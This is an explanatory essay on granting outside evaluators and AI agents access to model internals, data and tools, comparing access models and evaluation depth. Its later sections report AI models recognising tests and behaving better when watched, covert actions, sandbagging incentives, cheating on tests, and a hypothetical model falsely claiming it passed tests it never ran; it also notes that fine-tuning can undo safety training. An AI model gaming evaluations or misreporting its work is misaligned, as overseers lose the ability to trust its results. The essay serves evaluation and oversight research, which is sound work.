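# Broad access to AI model internals, data and tools: when it is justified, and how it is reviewed and revoked

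## What is a broad access grant, and what are the alternatives?

An access grant is permission for a named holder to perform certain actions on certain resources, for a period and under conditions. AI developers routinely issue grants to engineers who train a model, contractors who prepare its training data, outside evaluators who test it for dangerous capabilities, and, increasingly, AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and act through other software. A broad grant covers a whole class of resources or actions without requiring the holder to state a need for each item. Targeted access covers only the items that an agreed question or task requires.

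### The six parts of a grant

Every grant has a holder, a resource, a set of permitted actions, a duration, a purpose and conditions. Much of the vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They call the holder a "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability. If six people share one account, no log can show which of them opened a file. The resource is what the holder may access, and the permitted actions are what the holder may do with it, such as read, query, copy, alter or delete it. They can also include passing the permission on to someone else, which Saltzer and Schroeder call propagation.

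Duration can run from an hour to indefinitely. Permission that someone holds continuously, whether or not she uses it, is called standing access. Purpose is the job the access is for. It is probably the hardest part to enforce, because software can check who opens a file but not what she intends to do with it, so enforcement usually depends on a contract. Conditions are any other requirements, such as using a company laptop, logging every action or signing a confidentiality agreement.

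A grant can be broad in some respects and narrow in others. One week of read-only access to everything a company holds is broad in the resources it covers but narrow in its actions and duration. Standing authority to edit a single customer database is the opposite, and an agent with that authority could do more damage in an afternoon than someone with the read-only access does in a week.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between outside evaluators' access to a model, the information they receive about it and the time they are allowed. It reports that evaluators of Anthropic's models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With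 three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Shortening a grant can therefore hinder an honest holder more than one who wants to copy a file, which may take minutes.

### Internals, data and tools

The resources are model internals, data and tools. Model internals are a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its outputs), its activations (the values it computes on a given input), its gradients (which show how a result would shift if each weight changed) and its checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers save during training). Data includes the training data and the company's records, such as logs, test results, incident reports and messages between staff. Tools are the software through which a holder acts, such as a mail account, a code repository or a payment system.

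A holder can copy internals and data and keep the copy after the grant ends, so read access alone is dangerous. Charnock and colleagues note that even without a model's files, an evaluator may be able to work out details of its architecture from the probabilities it returns with its answers. An evaluator who works for several companies can also unintentionally pass on what she learned at one of them.

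Tool access is dangerous because it lets the holder take actions with outside effects, such as sending a message, deleting a record or making a payment. Using a tool only to read amounts to a data grant. Access can also become broad through permissions that each look modest. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on permissions for AI agents describes an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent combine information across systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

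### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Researchers classify access to models by how much of the system the holder can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions that later work mostly builds on. Black-box access lets the holder send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access gives full access to weights, activations and gradients, and lets the holder fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test findings.

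Casper and colleagues add a variant they call "de facto white-box" access, in which the holder can run any analysis on the company's servers but cannot copy the model's parameters. In terms of the six parts, the resource stays broad, but the company removes one action. The table summarizes what they say each form of access allows.

| What the holder can do | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
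|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model with chosen inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Use output probabilities to search for failures | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Use gradients and activations to search for failures | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tune the model | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Copy the model's parameters | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Examine training data, methods and source code | no | no | no | no | yes |

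The last row is easy to overlook. Someone who has all of a model's weights may still be unable to see the data or decisions that produced it.

Other writers define these categories differently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count training data as part of white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes it. Charnock and colleagues place a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues place it under grey-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" to mean access to the logs, prompts and records of tool use from a deployed system, without any of the model's internals. If a contract promises grey-box access without listing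 what that includes, the two sides may expect quite different things.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also use an invented incident to show the practical difference. An AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and stored documents, and can replay events on the components it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's supplier can test whether someone poisoned its fine-tuning data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to reason from stand-in models, so its conclusion deserves less confidence. They concede that real investigators often have partial access that fits none of these positions, such as the weights without the training data.

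### Five access models, from narrow to broad

Decisions about how much access to grant usually start from the principle of least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 formulation, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A mistake or a stolen password then exposes only what that job needed. The principle works best when someone can say in advance what the job requires, which is easier for a payroll clerk than for an investigator, who has to discover which records bear on her question.

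Five models of access run roughly from narrow to broad: per-item approval, just-in-time access, role-based access, broad access with carve-outs, and unrestricted access. The order is only rough because an hour of administrator rights gives broader access during that hour than a modest permanent role does. Companies often combine the models.

An invented case shows how a broad grant differs from the alternatives. A model in training starts to report that it has passed tests it never ran, and the company asks an outside researcher to find out why. (In July 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR published an outline of the questions that outside investigations of misbehaving AI agents should answer and the access those investigations might require.) The cause could be a bad batch of training data, or a scoring program that rewarded the model for claiming success rather than for succeeding. The best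 clue is a message thread showing that an engineer saw the same false reports two months earlier in training run 15, which the company then abandoned.

#### Per-item approval

One alternative to a broad grant is for the researcher to name each thing she wants and for someone at the company to agree or refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a rule a "prescript", a step that must come before access so that a person can judge whether the need is real.

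METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came close to this model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February 2026 report, used evidence that included five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

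The researcher would ask for the checkpoints from around the time the behaviour appeared, the training logs and the scoring code, and she might get all of them. But the people who decide on her requests may belong to the team whose choices she is examining. A larger difficulty is that she cannot ask for records she doesn't know exist. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of source that a company could open to an auditor, including checkpoint histories, escalation threads and records of computing use. She could use such a list to request categories of records, but she would probably never find out that there was a run 15 unless she came across it in a document or an interview.

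#### Just-in-time access

Here, each approval covers one task. She requests permission to compare the model's behaviour before and after the change, and an approver, or a rule the company wrote in advance, grants her access to the relevant checkpoints and logs for perhaps three days, after which the permission lapses. Microsoft recommends this pattern for agents, with minimal permissions by default, higher ones only while a task needs them, and an automatic return to the minimum afterwards. The automatic return is essential because temporary access with no expiry mechanism "becomes permanent access in practice".

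During her three days of access, the researcher can open files she could not have named beforehand. She might notice that the run numbers skip from 14 to 16. To follow that up, she has to make a second request and give a reason, and a gap in the numbering is a weak reason. If the approver refuses, she will know that something is missing but not what.

#### Role-based access

Under role-based access, the company attaches permissions to a job and gives them to whoever holds it. An "incident investigator" role might give access to all training logs, checkpoints and test results, including those from abandoned runs. Nobody approves the investigator's individual searches, because whoever designed the role already decided what it could access, quite possibly with a different sort of incident in mind.

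She would now find run 15 and see the same false reports in it. But she would learn that an engineer had noticed them only if the designer had thought to include staff messages. Otherwise, she might wrongly conclude that the company missed the problem.

Roles also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a general "Reader" role because its first task only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader access than intended. Microsoft recommends designing roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as creating a draft ticket. Open-ended inquiry is harder to divide into such units.

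#### Broad access with carve-outs

Under a broad access grant, someone has to justify leaving a resource out, rather than including it as in the narrower models. For example, under Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, while customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Outside such categories, Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

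On those terms the researcher has access to people, who, unlike a search function, can mention run 15 without being asked about it. She could also read the thread, unless a company lawyer had joined it and the company treated it as privileged. In that case she would know that some category of material was closed to her, and could write in her findings that something in it might bear on the cause, but she could not tell how much it held. The company draws up the exclusions once, but its staff have to apply them to each document, and staff who read "privileged" broadly could withhold a lot.

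#### Unrestricted access

If the grant has no exclusions, the company decides only whether to admit the auditor. Once admitted, she can read the thread whatever its legal status, see the customer data and the architecture, and take a copy of the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. With access this broad, she could reproduce it.

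Even so, she might not learn everything that happened. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that activations, and the full text in front of a model at a given moment, exist only briefly and that operators rarely save them. If nobody saved them during run 15, she can't recover them with any permission. She also won't find a warning that the engineer gave a colleague in the corridor and never wrote down.

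## When is a broad grant better than a narrow one?

A broad grant exposes items that the holder will never need, so whoever proposes one has to show that the harm from requiring item-by-item requests would outweigh the protection. Security specialists usually start from a presumption of narrow access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the defence think tank RUSI, bases its controls for outside evaluators on least privilege, need-to-know and time limits. It lists seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypass of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. The last three require no bad intent on the evaluator's part. But the study also describes how developers restrict access out of concern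 for security, leaving evaluators without the information they need.

Four arguments can justify a broad grant despite these risks. Each depends on facts about the task, the holder or the resource, and each has an objection that limits it.

### The holder cannot name in advance what will matter

A narrow grant gives its holder only what she can describe in a request. Part of some jobs is finding out what is relevant, so she can't describe everything she needs at the start. If an item she can't describe would change her conclusion, she will reach a wrong answer under a narrow grant, probably without noticing. The researcher investigating false test reports was in this position with training run 15.

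*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), a paper from IBM and the US Defense Department, describes the same difficulty in intelligence work. Several departments each hold a piece of information about an event, and which pieces belong together depends on the event and on how the analysts approach it. Permissions that follow the organisation chart are then either too rigid for staff to pool what they know or so broad that nobody can account for the risk.

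A catalogue might solve the problem without broad access. The company could give the researcher a dated list of every training run, including abandoned ones, and she could then request the records of run 15. This should work well for runs and checkpoints, which software can number automatically. It works less well for messages, because a thread's title seldom shows what is in it, and a summary detailed enough to be useful would disclose much of what the company wanted to hold back. Whoever compiles the catalogue may also leave out whatever seems unimportant. The argument for broad access is therefore stronger for a company's documents and conversations than for its model files, and it doesn't apply when someone can list beforehand what a job needs.

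### The grantor has an interest in what the holder does not see

An outside evaluator's findings can embarrass the company that gives her access, delay a product or draw a regulator's attention, so the company has a reason to withhold some of what she asks for. A narrow grant lets it do so, because it decides on each of her requests. If it refuses one on security grounds, outsiders can't tell whether those grounds are real. Her evidence will therefore be skewed toward what the company is comfortable showing.

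This can happen without bad faith. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, lists several incentives that lead US officials to classify too much. These include the wish to conceal misconduct or incompetence, but also a culture of secrecy and the fear of repercussions for failing to protect sensitive information. An official may lose her job for releasing the wrong document but will probably face no consequences for withholding a harmless one.

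A company's conflict of interest could also be addressed without wider access, by having an independent arbiter rule on each request and giving the company no vote. That would deal with self-serving refusals, but the arbiter could rule only on requests that someone makes, and would often depend on the company's account of the harm that disclosure would do. A broad grant with carve-outs also gives the company a say, but the company has to draft the exclusions before it knows which documents will turn out to be awkward.

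A determined company could still hide things from the holder of a broad grant. For instance, staff could move a sensitive conversation to the phone or to a channel that the grant excludes. But more people would have to help, and any of them might reveal what was hidden.

### Asking costs time that the task lacks

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argues that security systems exist to reduce the risks of granting access but rarely take account of the risks of refusing it. In the paper's example, an employee with a deadline arrives early and can't print his proposal because someone has changed the printer's configuration. The only remedy is to fix the configuration file himself, but he doesn't have permission to edit it and can't find the administrator.

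Every request takes time from the holder and the approver, and some work is worth little if it is late. Requiring approval for each request is usually sensible, but it can occasionally do more harm than the misuse it prevents. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, complained in September 2026 that evaluators whom developers invite to investigate an incident get only six days. If the developer took a day to answer each request, and each request depended on the previous answer, the evaluators could make only six requests.

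People in a hurry also get around the rules. In *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, Schneier discusses a paper which argues that users blocked by an official file-sharing system will find other ways to share files, and that these rarely offer the same confidentiality or records. Strict rules can therefore make an organisation less secure. The Washington Times (2004) reported that JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, found that military staff often gave documents too low a classification so that they could carry them more easily between meeting sites. In such cases, a broad grant should be compared with a narrow one whose limits people ignore.

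One objection to broad grants is that organisations should speed up approval instead. A rule can approve routine requests in seconds, and most work isn't urgent. J. William Leonard, who ran the US government's Information Security Oversight Office, agreed with much of JASON's critique but distinguished sharply between the battlefield and the Washington bureaucracy. He added that changes after September 2001 already let agencies share classified information in emergencies, even with people who lacked authorisation.

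Povey's partial answer is that advance approval only helps when someone foresaw the need. An administrator is unlikely to write a rule that lets ordinary users edit the printer file, because they may need to do so only once. But Leonard's point still limits the argument. An emergency justifies broad access only while it lasts, so an investigator with six days has a case for six days of broad access, not for standing access.

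### The resource is isolated or replaceable

Cheng and colleagues define risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage, so risk is small if either factor is small. Suppose a company puts a copy of a database on a machine with no outside connection. If someone with access corrupts the copy, they harm nobody else, and the company can restore it from a backup. Checking each request would cost more than the occasional accident, so the company may as well give access to the whole copy.

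The weakness of this argument is that backups can restore deleted files but can't undo someone reading a file or copying a model's weights. Isolation can also be weaker than the people who set it up believe.

Even so, a broad grant is still defensible for test environments, invented data and working copies whose contents would be worth little to anyone else. The "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe extends broad access to more valuable resources. It prevents researchers from copying the model's parameters, which removes one large harm but leaves others, such as harm from what researchers learn in their analysis.

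### A simple model of the choice

How these considerations trade off against each other depends on their size. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published method. It concerns a single item, such as one training log, and uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the holder will need the item.
- *v* is its value to her work if she does.
- *c* is the cost of asking for it.
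- *s* is the chance that she fails to obtain a needed item by asking, because she doesn't know it exists, the grantor refuses, or it arrives too late.
- *r* is the expected harm of granting it.

Under a broad grant, she has the item whether or not she needs it. The expected benefit is *pv* and the expected harm is *r*, so the net result is:

*pv* − *r*

Under a narrow grant, she asks only if she needs the item. That happens with probability *p* and costs *c*. With probability 1 − *s* she then obtains it, which brings the value *v* and the harm *r*. The net result is:

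*p*[(1 − *s*)(*v* − *r*) − *c*]

Broad access wins when the result for the broad grant is larger. Collecting the terms gives:

*p*(*sv* + *c*) > *r*[1 − *p*(1 − *s*)]

The left side is what the holder loses by having to ask, which includes both the value of needed items that never reach her and the burden of the requests. The right side is the extra harm of the broad grant, which is slightly less than *r* because the narrow grant would sometimes release the item too.

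Suppose she has a one-in-ten chance of needing the item (*p* = 0.1), it would be worth 50 if she did, and asking subtracts 1 from her payoff. The table gives three cases.

| Chance that asking fails (*s*) | Expected harm (*r*) | Loss from asking | Extra harm of a broad grant | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.92 | broad |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.905 | narrow |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1.1 | 18.4 | narrow |

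With *r* at 1, the better choice changes when *s* is about 0.16. *s* is higher when the holder doesn't know what exists or when the grantor would rather she didn't look. Urgency mostly raises *c*, the burden of a request. In the middle row of the table, broad access would be better if *c* were above about 6.6 instead of 1. Isolation lowers *r*, and in the same row broad access would be better if *r* fell below about 0.39.

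Real grants cover many items, some far more dangerous than others. Suppose there are 100 items, and asking for access fails a fifth of the time. Ninety-five have an expected harm of 1, and five have an expected harm of 20. Compared with requiring a request for every item, opening all 100 gains 17.1 on the ordinary items and loses 86.5 on the dangerous ones. Opening only the 95 keeps the gain and avoids the loss. In this model, the best of these options is therefore a broad grant with carve-outs. The choice of carve-outs seems to matter a great deal, because opening one dangerous item cancels the gain from about 96 ordinary ones.

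It also suggests that the holder should be able to request an excluded item. With these numbers, a request for one of the five dangerous items is worth 2.3 on average, after allowing for the harm. Outright refusal makes sense only once the expected harm reaches about 49, nearly as much as the item would be worth to the holder.

### Where the model fails

Adding up the harm of each item can understate the harm of holding them together. Two logs that reveal little separately may together reveal how a company trained its AI. A broad grant of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs, whereas a holder who obtains eight of them on request, about the number the model predicts, has only 28 pairs. If all 100 items were ordinary, the broad grant would be ahead by 18 before counting any extra harm from pairs. An average extra harm of 0.004 per pair would more than cancel that lead. Adding up the harms can also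 overstate the total, as when two documents contain the same secret and the second adds no harm.

Sources can also be more useful together than separately. The message thread about run 15 is hard to interpret without the training log, and the log alone doesn't show that anybody noticed the problem. An investigator may need the same combinations that worry a security officer, and the model can't be used to determine whether the added value outweighs the added risk.

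The other failure can arise because the grantor usually estimates *s* and *r*, and a grantor who prefers a narrow grant has reason to put *s* low and *r* high. Its estimate of *s* is hard to disprove, because no log records the requests that a holder didn't know to make. One could get a rough figure by giving a second investigator full access in a few cases and comparing the two investigators' findings, but that requires the access in dispute.

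As for *r*, the history of official secrecy shows how widely informed people can differ. The National Security Archive (2005), a research group that publishes declassified documents, gave a congressional subcommittee several estimates. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of President Reagan's National Security Council, thought in 1991 that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. Steven Garfinkel, then head of the Information Security Oversight Office, thought overclassification was only a 10% problem. His successor put it above 50%. Much smaller disagreements can matter in the model. In the first row of the table, a grantor that overstated the harm by a quarter would choose the narrow grant when the broad one was better.

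### JASON and the price of access

In its December 2004 report, *Horizontal Integration: Broader Access Models for Realizing Information Dominance*, the JASON panel called minimising risk "the wrong metric" and proposed that the government distribute information more widely until the risk reaches a level it has accepted. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted the government to set that level by deciding how many secret and top-secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, and what probability of losing a human source or a technical capability it would accept. These figures have to be above zero because every operation carries some risk.

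The panel thought the existing system left out people who needed to know. Reason's *Open-Source National Security* quotes a passage that mentions police, firefighters and medical first responders, who previously had almost no access to national intelligence.

JASON also wanted to assign risk to each transaction, rather than to the document alone. The Washington Times reported that it distinguished "soft access", a single viewing on a secure terminal by someone with a clearance, from "hard access", a paper copy of the same document for the same person. According to Cheng and colleagues, the panel suggested measuring risk in tokens, with one token equal to the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance see one document for one day, in electronic form only. People could trade tokens for different kinds of access, but Cheng and colleagues point out that JASON offered no uniform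 way to calculate how many tokens each kind should require. Secrecy News noted that the panel also did not consider how classification serves agencies' own political and bureaucratic interests. An agency that benefits from secrecy could presumably require more tokens to discourage access.

Cheng and colleagues tried to supply the missing calculation with a system that estimates the risk of each access. It allows anything below a "soft boundary" and refuses anything above a "hard boundary". In between, it allows the access with precautions, such as closer auditing, and deducts the amount above the soft boundary from the user's risk budget. If the soft boundary is 5 and an access scores 12, the system deducts 7. Managers periodically compare the risk each person has used with their results, and may adjust their budget.

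Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities in this scheme are guesses, but they argue that every access policy is a guess about the future and that theirs at least makes the guess explicit. They also claim that an organisation's total risk will always be below the sum of its users' budgets. That seems too strong, because access below the soft boundary doesn't count against a user's budget. A user could therefore collect any number of low-risk documents without using her budget, and the scheme would miss any harm that came from combining them.

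They also observe that people with high clearances are responsible for most leaks of classified information. One example is Edward Snowden, a contractor who took an archive of documents from the US National Security Agency. SIDtoday's *New IPT* (2004), an item from the agency's internal newsletter that is now public because it was in that archive, announced in March 2004 a team devoted to sharing raw data and analysts' knowledge with those who needed them. One leak doesn't prove that wider sharing was a mistake, but a price for access has to account for the possibility that a holder will copy everything.

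Part of JASON's view later appeared in official guidance. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had rejected the complete elimination of risk as a basis for agencies' classification guides, partly because it encourages overclassification. The guidance told agencies to mitigate risk, which is more cautious than JASON's view that they should raise risk to the highest level they could tolerate.

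### Optimistic access control

Povey reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He divides what a user might do into legitimate actions, which the rules explicitly allow, dangerous actions, which they explicitly forbid, and questionable actions, which may be proper but need more permission than the user normally has. Conventional systems block questionable actions, but an "optimistic" system permits and records them, and lets an administrator undo them afterwards. The employee could repair the printer file, and the administrator would later decide whether he had acted reasonably.

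Someone must certify in advance that each permitted action can be reversed, and the system must record enough information to reconstruct and reverse the action, using a log that users can only add to. Povey also assumes that most people behave well and rarely need such actions, and that the administrator can repair any damage. He would use optimistic controls where work is collaborative and urgent, as in health care, and keep conventional ones for accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience.

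These safeguards protect data from improper changes but not from disclosure. With them in place, an AI company could reasonably let an engineer or an agent edit a configuration file, but if someone copied a model's weights, the company could not undo it.

An organisation that grants access first and checks later has to rely on deterrence to prevent disclosure. In *Retroactive Security*, Lampson (2013) argues that computer security should focus on dealing with breaches after they happen. He gives the example that burglars stay out of his house because they fear prison. This kind of deterrence requires someone to identify and penalise the offender, and it works poorly against a person who expects to be out of reach.

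### Break-glass access in hospitals

Hospitals have the most experience with optimistic access. Under a "break-glass" procedure, a clinician can override the normal controls on a patient's record in an emergency, such as when the patient is unconscious and can't consent. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) explains, the clinician must give a reason, the software logs the access, and someone reviews it later.

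Staff seem to use such overrides much more than the name implies. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital whose record system relied heavily on exceptions, and found that their use was "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of users did so. These figures are second-hand and may describe the same logs, so it would be unwise to count them as separate confirmation.

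Heavy use may show that the hospital's normal permissions were too narrow for ordinary care, and not necessarily that anyone abused the override. But it undermines the later review, because overrides are no longer a sign of anything unusual and reviewers have too many to read. In *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, Peisert and Bishop (2010) likewise conclude that break-glass methods still have gaps, although they accept the need for some balance between too little access and too much.

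Prompt follow-up can greatly reduce repeat violations when a hospital can recognise improper access. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large academic medical center whom its monitoring system had flagged for opening records without permission. The center emailed 219 of them, chosen at random, the same night to say that it had identified the access and that it was a privacy violation. Of those 219, 4 (2%) opened records without permission again during the seven-month trial, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who received no warning. The high rate in the unwarned group suggests that logging access has little effect if nobody acts on the logs.

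The trial took place at one institution, and one author worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The employees mostly returned to the same patient's record, which looks more like curiosity about an acquaintance than a plan to steal data, and an email might not deter a thief. An AI company would also find misuse harder to spot. A hospital can check whether an employee belongs to the team treating a patient, but there is no comparable list of the files that an open-ended investigation should involve.

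### Employee-level access for outside researchers

Employee-level access gives an outsider roughly the same access as staff who do similar work. The company already trusts those employees with the material. If the outsider passes the same checks and works on the same equipment, she adds one person to a group that may number in the hundreds, so the additional risk may be modest.

An outside researcher with broad access can run experiments that an ordinary customer can't. She is probably freer than an employee to ask awkward questions, because she owns no shares in the company and doesn't depend on its managers for promotion. If she works with several developers, she may also keep them from unknowingly repeating one another's research.

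Leicht also thinks that many of the worst risks come from a company's internal decisions, such as how to set up a training run, which it may make long before there is a finished model to test. He therefore wants a few outsiders permanently inside each major developer, where they could follow internal messages, look through logs and ask to speak to executives. Anthropic's 2026 agreement with METR is a step in this direction. Leicht prefers independent organisations to government officials for this role, partly because he thinks officials lack the expertise and partly because he considers it too intrusive for the state to place its own people inside private companies.

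The comparison with employees is imperfect, however. An outside researcher might take what she learns to a competitor, and she may be less independent than she looks. If she hopes to keep her access, she has a reason to soften her criticism, as does any researcher who hopes to get access later. Refusing the company's money doesn't remove that incentive, because the access itself is valuable.

Leicht concedes that evaluators who know a company's staff well are less likely to confront them. He thinks the problem is worst while companies can choose whether to admit evaluators, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be tougher. He also suggests rotating evaluators and building up more organisations that can do the work, but he regards the problem as unsolved in the long run. A mandate would make evaluators less afraid of losing access, but they could still be reluctant to confront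 friends, which is presumably why he also wants the government to oversee them.

The case for employee-level access is strongest for a few carefully vetted people investigating how a company behaves. It is weaker for a researcher who can list the checkpoints, training functions and computing time her experiment needs. If the company has no reason to refuse them, a targeted grant should serve her about as well.

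## How much access does a rigorous evaluation of a model need?

An evaluator's access limits what she can conclude. To show that a model can do something dangerous, she needs one convincing example, and black-box access may be enough to find it. It is much harder to show that the model can't do it, or wouldn't. If she finds nothing, a filter may have blocked the answer, she may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Evaluators ask for deeper access mainly to rule out such explanations.

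Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so a black-box evaluator has to guess which ones matter, and the results partly reflect those guesses. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that it doesn't. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and a few documents.

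### What each kind of access adds

One modest addition is access to the raw text of a model's reasoning. If a model fails a chemistry test, this text may show whether the model lacked the answer or withheld it. It may also show that the model suspected it was being tested.

Access to versions without safeguards goes further. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and often add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs. A customer who gets no answer can't tell which of these was responsible, or whether the model could have answered at all. An evaluator can test the model and its protections separately if she has a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and permission to turn the classifiers off. She then has a better idea of what someone could do with the model after getting past the protections. Charnock and colleagues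 point out that this access would also give a malicious evaluator a more useful tool, for instance for planning a cyberattack.

Fine-tuning helps evaluators because safety training can suppress an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator can use the same method to check whether a seemingly missing ability returns. She has to keep the number of examples small, because with too many she might teach the model the ability instead of uncovering it.

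Output probabilities make rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model picks the harmful option in a multiple-choice test once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that choice. If she can see the probability the model gives to each option, a single query shows her the 1-in-10,000 rate.

An evaluator can use gradients to search systematically for failures, by calculating which changes to an input would push the model furthest toward a harmful answer. With activations, she can look for information that the model holds but doesn't express. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Sample conversations could reveal tailoring but couldn't rule it out. It would be stronger evidence against tailoring if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the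 user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. In practice, the evaluator would know only that the classifiers she tried had failed, and a better one might succeed.

Checkpoints let an evaluator compare the model at different stages of training. If a model stops mentioning that it suspects it is being tested, she can find out roughly when the change happened. To find out why, she needs training records, which show what the company was doing to the model at that point. Records also save time. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning usually depends on settings that a developer's staff chose after weeks or months of trials, and an evaluator who can copy those settings needn't repeat the work. Access to the company's own test results lets her concentrate on what it hasn't tested.

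### Models that recognise tests

Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence came from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought that white-box methods had proved most useful on such models, and that no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed one. The argument for using them on closed models has since focused on evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to distinguish a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators should now assume that this awareness affects every black-box result.

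Its best evidence is an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The edits targeted one factor, so the results strongly suggest that tests can understate misbehaviour when a model recognises them. The results are weaker evidence that evaluators need full white-box access, because the researchers needed permission to edit the reasoning text but didn't need the model's activations or weights.

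The case for access to activations depends more on Anthropic's tests of its own models. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning text at a rate of 0.8%, but its tools for reading activations indicated unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. The 6.5% figure depends on the accuracy of the tools, since nobody has an independent record of when a model is aware of a test. The suppression experiments are more persuasive because they changed what the models did.

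OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how reasoning text helped Apollo interpret a test of GPT-5.5. Apollo gave the model a reason to underperform by letting it learn that high scores might lead the company to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning text showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the versions without the incentive. This showed Apollo's reviewers that the reassuring score might not predict how the model would behave in real use.

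Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned being tested far less often, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without writing this down. An evaluator with only the reasoning text can't tell which, and activations seem likely to help most in this situation. Opus 4.6 posed the opposite problem. According to a forum post by Ivanov that quotes Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo gave the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate the model's alignment.

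Apollo wants evaluators to have access to at least the model's raw reasoning text, its activations, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and the relevant tools. If a company can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use something equivalent. It also proposes that they get whatever kinds of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This last proposal is probably the easiest to defend, because a company that bases its safety claims on activations would find it hard to argue that analyzing them is too immature a method for others to use, although it could still object on security grounds.

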